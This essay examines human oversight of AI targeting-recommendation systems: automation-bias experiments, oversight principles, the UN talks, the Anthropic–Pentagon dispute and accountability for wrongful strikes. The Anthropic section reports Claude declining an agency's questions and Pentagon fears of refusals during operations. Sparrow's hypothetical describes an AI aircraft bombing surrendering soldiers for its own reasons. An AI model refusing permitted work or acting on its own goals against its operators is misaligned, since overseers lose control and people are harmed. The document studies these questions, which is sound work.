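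An explanation can easily raise trust without adding information. If the software displays its reasons for labelling an object a drone, such as that it is small, silent and heading for the depot, the crew has no more radar data than before, but the label sounds better reasoned. The experiments by Holbrook and colleagues did not test explanations, but they showed that confidence can easily rise without any gain in accuracy. When the robot's random answer agreed with theirs, participants who kept their choice became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale. Participants also changed their minds slightly more often when the machine talked to them than when it used a text box, in 69 per cent of disagreements against 65, although its answers were no better.

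A good explanation should give the officer something she can check. "Military compound, based on a record last reviewed in 2016" gives her a reason to look for a newer image. She probably wouldn't have that reason if the explanation were "Military compound, because of its walls and layout".

Some evidence from outside the military supports forcing a delay. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals, in which measures that made people think more analytically reduced overreliance on AI. Such measures can include a period of reflection before the AI's advice appears, or showing the advice only on request. However, participants in the drone study committed to an answer before they heard the robot's, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. The study had no comparison group that heard the robot first, so it is unclear how much committing early helped.

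Judging from Kabul, delay seems most useful when people use it to look for evidence that could prove them wrong. For the crew beside the runway, a 60-second pause would be wasted if they only stared at the same track, but it would be long enough to call the control tower. Greipl similarly expects time restrictions to help but doubts they will be enough.

An independent second review looks promising, but none of these experiments tested one in targeting. The benefit depends heavily on independence. If two officers each miss 40 per cent of the software's mistakes and work independently, both will miss only 16 per cent. But if the second officer sees the first one's approval and accepts it without checking three-quarters of the time, 34 per cent of the mistakes get through, compared with 40 per cent with one officer.

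In the study by Tossell and colleagues, opposing advice undid much of the effect of the first recommendation, so an officer whose job is to argue against a strike could have real influence. But the cadets also moved towards whichever advice came last, which suggests that a commander would do better to receive the cases for and against the strike together, before deciding, than one after the other. The officer arguing against the strike also needs a direct line to the crew and the authority to stop the attack, because otherwise the missile may hit before her objection reaches them.

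### Would people do better alone?

Supporters of military AI can fairly reply that people make terrible mistakes without it. The analysts in Kabul erred despite having hours of video, and the gunship crew at Kunduz targeted a hospital based on a verbal description. Tired and frightened people may do worse than mediocre software.

The experiments do not refute this argument, because the researchers deliberately supplied a great deal of bad advice. The results show that people will follow a poor adviser, but they do not show that following a good one does harm. Whether deference helps depends on how accurate the software is in the conditions where people use it. A person who is right 75 per cent of the time can raise her accuracy to 90 per cent by always agreeing with software that is right 90 per cent of the time. With the figures reported for Maven in 2024, the same habit would have lowered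 an analyst's accuracy from 84 to 60 per cent.

Armed forces could compare the arrangements in a randomised trial. Serving operators would judge recorded tracks whose true identity the organisers knew. Some would work without the software, some would see its label immediately, and others would give their own answer before seeing it. The organisers would also record how the software performed without a person. The trial would need to use the real system, with its usual errors, and a realistic share of threats. It should also include unfamiliar conditions, such as snow or decoys, without warning the operators.

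The trial should count wrongful attacks and missed threats separately. It should also run for whole shifts, since an operator who questions labels early in a shift may stop doing so later. Even then, it could not reproduce the fear of a crew that expects to be attacked.

By the usual statistical standards, an army would need about 2,300 decisions on harmless tracks under each arrangement to distinguish a 2 per cent rate of wrongful attacks from a 1 per cent rate, and more if a small group made them all. Twenty operators who each judge 15 tracks an hour make 2,400 decisions in an eight-hour shift, so the army could run a first comparison of wrongful attacks within a week. Missed threats would need a separate test with more hostile tracks, because if one track in a hundred is hostile, 2,300 tracks contain only about 23 threats.

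## What human-oversight principles require

A trial of this kind would show how often people catch a system's mistakes, but official principles on human oversight seldom set a required rate. Most rely on a short phrase, such as "appropriate levels of human judgment" or "meaningful human control". Governments have argued over this wording for more than a decade because the phrases differ in whom they bind, which systems they cover and how much the person in charge must understand.

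### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The directive binds the Pentagon and the armed services, but it is an internal order, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

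The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. American diplomats have defended the vagueness by arguing that no single level of judgement suits every weapon. They have a point, since a ship's gun that must stop a missile within seconds cannot wait for the review that a planned strike on a city block needs. But an officer cannot tell from the directive whether ten seconds is enough for a particular decision.

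The directive is more concrete about what must happen before anyone uses a weapon. Engineers must test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them. Supervised defences that protect a crewed ship or base from sudden attack are exempt from this review, and the deputy defence secretary can waive it for other weapons when there is an urgent military need. The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to report waivers of the directive to Congress and explain them, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

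During an attack, the weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or seek further instructions. Operators must have controls they can understand and a way to switch the weapon off. The directive has much less on what should happen after an attack.

The directive's central requirement concerns the weapon's design. A weapon whose screen gives the operator everything she needs can comply even if, on a busy night, she approves each target without reading the screen. The directive leaves that problem to training and to the general duty to follow the law of war.

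### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It argued that a machine should not apply force without any human control, and that someone who presses a fire button because a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, has no real control.

In 2016 the group Article 36 set out what human control of autonomous weapons would require. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user should have accurate information about the aim of the attack, how the system works and where it will operate. People should be able to judge and intervene in time, and someone should be accountable afterwards. The list is not binding, but the same accurate information would be just as useful to an officer who approves targets from a decision-support system.

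The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a more exact definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Its two conditions, tracking and tracing, apply to any autonomous system, including a self-driving car.

Tracking means that the system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose a commander wants to destroy lorries because they carry ammunition. If one of them is carrying patients instead, his reason does not apply to it, and a system that tracks his reasons would not attack it. A weapon that measures only heat and shape would. A human supervisor can make up for this weakness only if she can find out what the lorry is carrying in time to stop the attack.

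Tracing means that people can trace the system's actions to at least one person involved in its design or use who could understand its capabilities and likely effects. That person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them morally responsible. This is hard to satisfy because an engineer may know a classifier's error rates but not where the army will use it, while the officer knows the place but not the error rates. Many people then take part in the decision, but none of them understands enough to meet the condition.

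The account distinguishes control from having someone at a button. The border laser's automatic "keep-out" zones serve its designers' aim of protecting aircraft without anyone intervening, while an operator who approves every label adds nothing to tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain what kind of relation control is, but neither of their conditions sets a threshold, so a procurement officer would still have to decide how many relevant facts a weapon must respond to before it is acceptable.

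"Meaningful" is also no more precise than "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the American delegation defended "judgment" as the better word. It argued that an operator who approved a weapon's suggestions by reflex could control its every function and still exercise almost no judgment. The American government and its critics agree that pressing a button does not prove much about human oversight, but they disagree about whether an international rule should address the problem.

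### The Red Cross position

Since 2021 the ICRC has asked states for a treaty that would prohibit both autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and autonomous weapons that target people. Part of the concern is that a sensor may be unable to detect that a soldier is wounded or surrendering, and so no longer a lawful target.

The ICRC would allow other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, and for a limited time over a limited area. It also says a person should be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

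A requirement to supervise attacks in time to stop them is hard to meet when one person watches many weapons. Suppose a supervisor oversees 12 armed drones, each of which gives 20 seconds' notice before it attacks, and she needs 15 seconds to check a target. She can check every target if the notices arrive one at a time, but if two arrive together, one drone will fire before she has checked its target.

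The ICRC advises states to have people make the legal judgements themselves and use the output of decision-support systems as one source among several, but it does not seek a ban on these systems. Its proposed treaty would not make this advice binding, because the treaty would cover only autonomous weapons.

### The UN talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The 2025 draft text from a group of government experts described an autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. The draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and included limits on the type of target and on the duration, area and scale of use.

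By the autumn of 2026 the experts had agreed on the elements of a possible instrument but not on its legal status, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol on that basis.

The convention's Review Conference, which meets every five years, ran from 16 to 21 November. It gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. The conference did not adopt a prohibition or open treaty negotiations.

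Much of the effort went into choosing the verb for the mandate. The chair proposed a two-year mandate to "negotiate" a binding protocol, while an American working paper proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding text, according to press reports collected in Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028. The U.S. Wanted Slower Talks*. Some states rejected "negotiate", so the final mandate is to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

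Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, but I find the ICRC's more convincing because decisions require consensus. Any state that opposes binding rules can block them again in 2028 and keep building the weapons in the meantime.

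The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so it could start separate negotiations, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. In one of its committees, 163 states backed a resolution in October 2026 calling for talks on an instrument. Such resolutions do not bind states, and the countries that make most of the weapons might not join a treaty negotiated there.

Other international statements cover more systems but are also voluntary. A General Assembly resolution of December 2024 requested states' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. The "blueprint" from the 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in Seoul covers decision support and calls for human involvement in its use. About 60 countries endorsed it, but China did not. The United States and China declined to endorse the statement from the next summit, in Spain in February 2026.

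### Britain's broader policy

British policy is broader than the American directive. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) commits the Ministry of Defence to "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. A person may supervise such a weapon as it operates or control it by setting limits in advance. The ministry thus rejects a general rule that somebody must approve each shot.

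The same policy sets five principles for all military AI, including software that never releases a weapon. One requires clear human responsibility and a defined way to control a system throughout its life. Another requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of the system and its outputs. In November 2024 the ministry added internal rules, JSP 936, which require parts of the ministry to appoint senior officers responsible for AI and to assess its risks.

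These rules bind the ministry and the armed forces, but a later government can rewrite them. "Context-appropriate" is about as flexible as the American "appropriate". The British rules add a requirement that an officer who buys or uses a target-recommendation system answer questions about understanding and responsibility, even though the system is not a weapon.

| Formula | Does it cover software that only recommends targets? | Before an attack | During an attack | After an attack |
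|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Only as part of a weapon | Realistic tests, and senior approval for most autonomous weapons | Weapon keeps to the intended time and area; operator can switch it off | Little on individual attacks |
| Article 36 | Not written for it | Predictable technology and accurate information | Timely judgement and a chance to intervene | Someone is accountable |
| Tracking and tracing | Yes, if applied to the people and software together | Somebody can understand the system and its effects | Conduct responds to the relevant reasons and facts | People can trace the outcome to that person |
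| Red Cross | Through separate advice | Two prohibitions, and limits on other autonomous weapons | Effective supervision and timely intervention | Existing legal duties |
| UN draft of 2025 | No | Limits on targets, area, duration and scale | Context-appropriate judgement and control | States remain responsible under existing law |
| British policy | Yes | Risk assessment and understanding by users | Supervision, or limits set in advance | Clear human responsibility |

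### The gap around target recommendations

Directive 3000.09 applies to weapons, and a program that recommends targets is not a weapon. The directive therefore does not cover most of the software that Maven and similar platforms provide.

The directive does cover a Patriot in manual mode, which it classifies as a semi-autonomous weapon. If Maven labels a building a command post, an officer approves the strike, and an aircraft drops a guided bomb, the directive requires the bomb to hit the target the officer selected but does not cover the program that led her to select it. The rule about the bomb gives people in the building less protection as the program becomes more persuasive.

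The gap is limited to the weapons rule. Officers have a legal duty to verify a target whatever tool they use. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles, which cover all its AI, also require staff to use appropriate judgement and care and to remain responsible for the results. But the principles do not require a standalone recommendation system to go through the two rounds of senior review that a new autonomous weapon usually needs.

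There is a practical case for treating the two differently. Armed forces use decision-support software for many tasks, and a senior board could not review every map or search tool. A better boundary would depend on what the software contributes. A program that translates radio messages may not need special review, but one that nominates people or buildings for attack probably does, even if a person approves each nomination.

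On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive to account for AI's rapid progress. The same memorandum replaced the previous administration's policy on AI in national security (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). As of late November, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive. Tan (2026) argued in July for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them (*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*). An update that changed only the definition of an autonomous weapon would not change how the directive treats recommendation software.

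In April the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the text, and NDTV published its account as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes an expected shift from current practice, in which a human initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

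The doctrine acknowledges that reliance on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and requires unambiguous ethical guidelines. It does not supply them.

### Humans decide, or humans approve

The American government answers demands for new rules by saying that people make the decisions and that the existing law of war is enough. Responding to Bloomberg, the Pentagon said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This statement describes present practice, so it does not contradict a doctrine about future systems or guarantee that the practice will continue.

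The legal half of the reply is fairly strong. Distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to any attack, and using software does not exempt a commander from them. An army that already ignores these duties may also ignore a new treaty. A rigid rule could lead to deaths if it stopped a ship from firing automatically at a salvo of missiles.

But a general duty does not specify what a screen should show or how many targets one officer may review in an hour. Other areas of military safety have detailed rules for this reason. Pilots have a general duty to fly carefully, but air forces still give them checklists and limit their flying hours.

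Critics mainly question the claim that humans decide. A logged approval records that somebody pressed a button, but not what she knew or whether she could have refused. Experiments on approval give this worry some support, though most tested students and civilians. One critic quoted by Small Wars Journal wants rules that make oversight "meaningful rather than ceremonial". The same article quotes Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa. She argues that developers' decisions increasingly determine the outcome as systems become more autonomous, so a check on the final approval comes too late to catch some mistakes.

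The public can rarely tell which side is right about a given strike, because the facts needed to judge the approval are in classified logs. Anews notes that public information does not always establish how much people were involved in individual attacks. This is a reason to ask for better evidence about approvals, but it does not prove that most approvals are meaningless.

### Four tests for one approval

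A record of whether the officer had the information she needed, had time to use it, could refuse the recommendation, and could check it against information from outside the system that produced it would reveal much more than the word "approved".

Suppose that at night a decision-support system labels a walled building "command post" with a score of 0.9. An aircraft overhead has enough fuel to wait 12 minutes. The officer on duty needs five minutes to review the damage estimate and pass on an order, so she has seven minutes to decide whether the label is right.

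**Information.** Her screen shows the label, the score and a three-week-old satellite image. It does not show that the label depends mainly on a record nobody has reviewed for eight years, or that a clinic has since asked the army's liaison cell to register a building on the same street, so she has no way of knowing that she should doubt the label. The approval would pass this test only if the display showed the age and source of the evidence, the nearby protected sites and the alternatives the system evaluated.

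**Time.** Checking the live video takes four minutes and calling the liaison cell takes five, so she can do only one in seven minutes. If two more nominations arrive at the same time, she has an average of two minutes and twenty seconds for each, and cannot complete either check for all three. A rule that guaranteed seven minutes per decision would therefore help little without a limit on the number of decisions.

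**Authority to refuse.** The written procedure lets her reject the target, but if the system then sends the nomination to another officer without recording her objection, she has only delayed the strike. She also needs a way to stop the aircraft if the liaison cell calls back after she has approved the strike.

An inspector can check the records for signs that officers' authority to refuse is merely formal. Suppose a later review finds that 100 of 1,000 nominations were wrong, and that officers refused only four. Even if all four refusals were correct, 96 mistakes got through. The inspector needs to know the error rate as well as the refusal rate, because officers have little reason to refuse when the software is almost always right.

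**Independent check.** The live video and the liaison cell's file do not depend on the old record, so either could expose the mistake. A second program that reads the same record would add almost nothing. Calling the cell is better than checking the video here, because a clinic may look like any other walled building from above. If the officer reaches the cell and learns about the clinic, she has good reason to hold fire until someone identifies the buildings.

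Passing one test does not make up for failing another. The officer would still approve the wrong building if she had an hour and full authority to refuse, but all her information came from the old record. She would do little better with perfect information and only ten seconds to read it.

None of the formulas explicitly requires all four. Article 36's list covers information and time. Directive 3000.09 requires controls that operators can understand and a way to switch a weapon off. An independent check gets the least attention, although the Article 57 duty to do everything feasible to verify a target comes close to requiring one.

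The tests can also apply to weapons that fire too fast for anyone to approve each shot. No sailor can check a missile seconds before impact, but the captain who switches on automatic fire may have had an hour to look at the civil air traffic, ask a controller about it and choose a different mode. In that case, the tests should apply to the captain's decision to switch it on.

### Anthropic's contract and the Pentagon

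An AI supplier can also try to set limits through its contract. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. The two sides failed to reach an agreement.

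In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. This let the Pentagon bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the courts reached different results.

On 27 August a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic. It found that the Pentagon had misused a law about the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national-security system. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

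On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the statute in that case covers risks from "any person". The majority held that the Pentagon did not have to show hostile intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the statute as requiring malicious intent.

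The majority relied on two episodes. Claude declined to answer questions from an agency's researchers, and Anthropic objected that an operation the Pentagon was considering would break its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Pentagon feared loss of life if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The court found this fear reasonable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer add that Anthropic had resolved the earlier refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after deployment.

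Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the request yet, so the September judgment stands for now, as does the California ruling on the other statute.

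The Pentagon has a serious argument against refusals during operations. A crew that has planned around a tool could be in danger if the tool stops working halfway through, and a company far from the battlefield may know little about the situation. Unlike a supplier's executives, officers also answer to an elected government. The argument is weaker against contractual limits, because planners know about them in advance and can choose another tool for the excluded tasks.

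Neither court had to decide how much human judgement an attack requires. Even if the Pentagon had accepted both of Anthropic's limits, the ban on fully autonomous weapons would not by itself have stopped Claude from recommending targets for an officer to approve. The ban would also have applied only to Anthropic's models, so the Pentagon could have bought another company's model for the excluded work.

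### Bills in Congress

Congress could set limits that apply whichever company supplies the software. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules into its draft of the annual defence bill, most of them from a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy.

Directive 3000.09 requires systems to be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Senate draft keeps that phrase but would make the Pentagon "ensure" that people do exercise such judgment. According to the Arms Control Association, systems would have to allow supervision and intervention, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses.

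The record-keeping rule could do the most to make approvals testable, because an inspector could reconstruct what the software recommended and why. To apply the four tests, the inspector would also need to know what the officer saw, how long she took and whether she checked anything else. Operational testing could be a weak point, because the bill relies on the Pentagon's office for it, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds.

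Other parts of the draft set firmer limits. They would ban the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, and in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would also ban AI in nuclear targeting, which the committee's draft does not cover.

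It is less clear how far the Senate text would close the gap around AI recommendations. It would ban AI from applying lethal force without appropriate human judgement, but the Pentagon could argue that an officer's approval always counts as that judgement. An amendment proposed to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June addresses recommendations more directly by listing systems that recommend targets without meaningful human control among the risks of military AI.

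The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. The bill would set up a programme to report and fix AI incidents across the Defense Department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed eight days earlier, partly because of a dispute over military action against Iran.

As of 17 November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in that month's elections, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee from January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The human-judgement rules may therefore return even if this year's bill fails, but President Trump could veto them.

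## Who answers for an AI-assisted error

Suppose the officer approves the strike on the walled building because of the eight-year-old record, and the building turns out to be the clinic. The officer, her commander, her state and the company that supplied the software could each have to answer for the deaths. The rules for each differ, mainly in what someone must have known or intended.

### What each kind of responsibility requires

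Under Article 4 of the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001), a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, including its armed forces. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies this rule to autonomous systems by holding responsible the officials who authorise their use, since those officials are organs of the state.

A state is responsible for hitting a clinic if the strike broke a rule, even if the state did not mean to hit it. A mistaken strike may break no rule, because the duty to verify a target covers only what is feasible. If the strike did break one, the state owes full reparation. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, notes that the Pentagon makes "ex gratia" payments to families without admitting wrongdoing and does not intend them as full reparation.

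Convicting an individual of a war crime requires a guilty state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. An officer who sincerely believes a clinic is a command post does not intend to attack civilians, even if her belief is unreasonable, so soldiers are usually not criminally liable for honest mistakes. This rule protects some who hardly tried to avoid an error as well as those who could not have avoided it.

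National military law can partly fill that gap. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026) suggests Article 92 of the American military code, which punishes neglect of duty. A prosecutor would have to show that the officer had a duty to check and culpably neglected it, but not that she meant to hit a clinic. The offence carries much lighter penalties than murder.

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is easier to prove than intent. But the rule applies only if those forces committed a crime, as the legal research site Rethinking SLIC points out. Software cannot commit a crime, and an officer who makes an honest mistake while using it has not committed one either. A prosecutor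 would then have to charge the commander over his own orders and prove the commander's intent.

A supplier's responsibility depends first on its contract. The army can claim if the software does not perform as promised, but the clinic's patients are not parties to the contract. Product law often lets victims sue over a defect without proving intent. But in the United States, the Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) protects military suppliers from many design claims. The protection applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier disclosed any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. This test is hard to apply to a learned model, because officials can specify how accurate the model must be but not how it will tell a clinic from a command post.

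The aftermath of Iran Air 655 shows how these rules can combine. The Pentagon found nobody culpable. Victims' families sued the United States and companies that helped make the Aegis system, but an American appeals court rejected the claims in 1992 because they arose from combat. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to settle Iran's case at the International Court of Justice, without accepting legal liability, and no court held any person or company responsible for the 290 deaths.

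### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 to describe harm caused by a learning machine whose behaviour its maker could not foresee. Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) turned the idea into an argument against autonomous weapons. Sparrow imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers. It acts for reasons of its own, such as the burden of guarding prisoners, and not because of a targeting error. He asks whom a court should try for the bombing.

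The designers built the machine to make its own choices, so the attack does not reflect the designers' intentions. The officer who launched it could not control what it chose. Punishing the machine makes no sense. Yet Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Relatives are entitled to know who decided and why, and an army that cannot tell them treats its enemies "like vermin". He concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

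Sparrow's argument depends on a very strong kind of autonomy. He accepts that "fire and forget" weapons, which pursue a target without further guidance, raise no new ethical question. A Patriot battery that follows written rules is much closer to these weapons than to his imaginary aircraft. He also concedes that human approval of each lethal decision avoids the problem in the short to medium term, though he expects war to become too fast for people to keep that role.

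If a person approved the strike, there is no responsibility gap in Sparrow's sense, because somebody decided. Other gaps can remain. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) distinguishes a failure to explain a decision from an "active responsibility gap", in which nobody is aware, able or motivated enough to prevent the harm. The clinic case fits the second description well, because the officer didn't know how old the record was, and the person who kept it didn't know that anyone was about to rely on it.

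The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that human warfare already has an accountability gap, since a soldier who sincerely mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank commits no war crime. He considers autonomous weapons a problem only if they widen that gap. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, agrees that the gap exists but not that armies must tolerate it. She also doubts that anyone can measure whether AI widens it, because statistics on human targeting errors are lacking and human errors are increasingly hard to separate from AI errors.

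Heller makes a strong case that removing the software would not necessarily produce a culprit. The Kunduz strike involved no reported AI, and it led to discipline but no war-crimes trial. But software can repeat the same flaw across hundreds of strikes, each approved in good faith by a different officer.

The wrong person can also get the blame. Bo cites studies of aviation accidents in which responsibility stayed with the pilot even as automated systems took over more of the flying. An officer who approves targets could similarly be blamed for data she could not inspect. As of 2025, Bo knew of no war-crimes prosecution over AI-enabled targeting, so one can only guess how a court would divide the blame.

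### Assigning duties before the strike

One answer to Sparrow is to settle responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that someone who takes a prestigious office could agree to answer for whatever the machine does. The relatives would then always have someone to hold responsible. But agreeing to take the blame is different from having done wrong, and a general's signature on such an agreement would not allow a criminal court to convict him of intending an attack.

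Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, instead relies on the chain of command, which already divides responsibility among people with different tasks. This works better if each person answers for something they control. The official who sets an alert threshold would answer for the error rate it allows, the data manager for the age of the records, and the commander for how many nominations each officer must review in an hour. If the rules require a yearly review and the clinic's record is eight years old, an inspector can show the failure without knowing what anyone intended.

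The law of armed conflict gives this approach some support. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* argues that the duty to verify a target applies throughout the targeting process, including the stages that use AI. Bo goes further in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). Targeting platforms let planners choose datasets and flag old data, so in her view failing to configure them properly would itself breach the duty to take precautions.

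Assigning duties can also push blame downwards. A clerk who must review 20,000 records a year has to check 80 each working day, which leaves six minutes for each. If that is too little time to find a clinic, whoever set the workload is responsible.

### When reliance becomes recklessness

A reckless person knows about a serious risk and takes it without good reason, while a negligent person should have noticed the risk but did not. Some courts treat recklessness as enough for a war crime, but negligence is ordinarily not enough.

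Suppose a commander has read that his software mislabels 40% of vehicles in snow. He looks reckless if he still orders strikes in snow based on the label alone when a drone could check each vehicle. If he never asked how the software performs in snow, he is probably only negligent, unless he avoided asking because he suspected the answer. If he ordered a drone check and the camera failed to show the passengers, he may have done nothing wrong.

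A commander who knowingly relies on an unverified system can be reckless, but the lack of verification alone does not prove it. The prosecutor must show that the commander realised civilians might be hit and had no good reason to accept that risk. A known error rate alone does not prove recklessness either, since human analysts also make errors.

Automation bias makes this awareness harder to prove. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) contrasts two operators. One foresees that a weapon may hit a bus full of civilians and lets it continue, while the other never perceives the danger. The operator who trusts the machine most may therefore be the hardest to convict. According to the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, Bo similarly concluded in 2021 that even standards lower than direct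 intent would often fail when people work with autonomous systems, because the systems change what people perceive.

If liability depends on whether commanders knew the risks, they also have a reason not to commission tests of AI systems, since testing creates evidence that they knew. A legal duty to test would remove much of the advantage of not knowing.

Courts and states disagree about whether recklessness is enough:

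- The Yugoslavia tribunal held in the Galić case that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts "wilfully". The ICRC's study of customary law also includes recklessness.
- ICC judges have generally read that court's rule on intent to exclude it.
- The American military normally takes "willfully" to mean deliberately, as Kumar reports. She argues that this reading would not protect Americans from international criminal responsibility.
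- Cox (2021), in *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes*, finds that tribunals have accepted recklessness only in specific, limited conditions.

The American strike on the school in Minab is a current example of this dispute. In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The same mission had accused Israel of *intentionally* attacking a civilian object when it bombed Tehran's Evin prison, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. The US government rejected the findings about its strikes. The findings are not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court applies.

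Bo argues that the failure to verify the school was so apparent that the planners could hardly deny having at least accepted the risk. I am not persuaded. The outdated data on the site prove awareness only if somebody knew they were out of date or saw the school in newer images. If nobody did, the planners were grossly careless, which fits neglect of duty better than a war crime. Deciding between the two requires records of what the planners saw.

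### "No way of knowing"

Such records may be missing even when a military has spoken publicly about its software. On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that machine learning had helped narrow down the targets (reported in The National, *US used AI to find targets for strikes on Syria and Yemen*, 2024). One strike, in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim, killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing near a parked car. The military later accepted that it had killed him by mistake and sent his family a letter of condolence.

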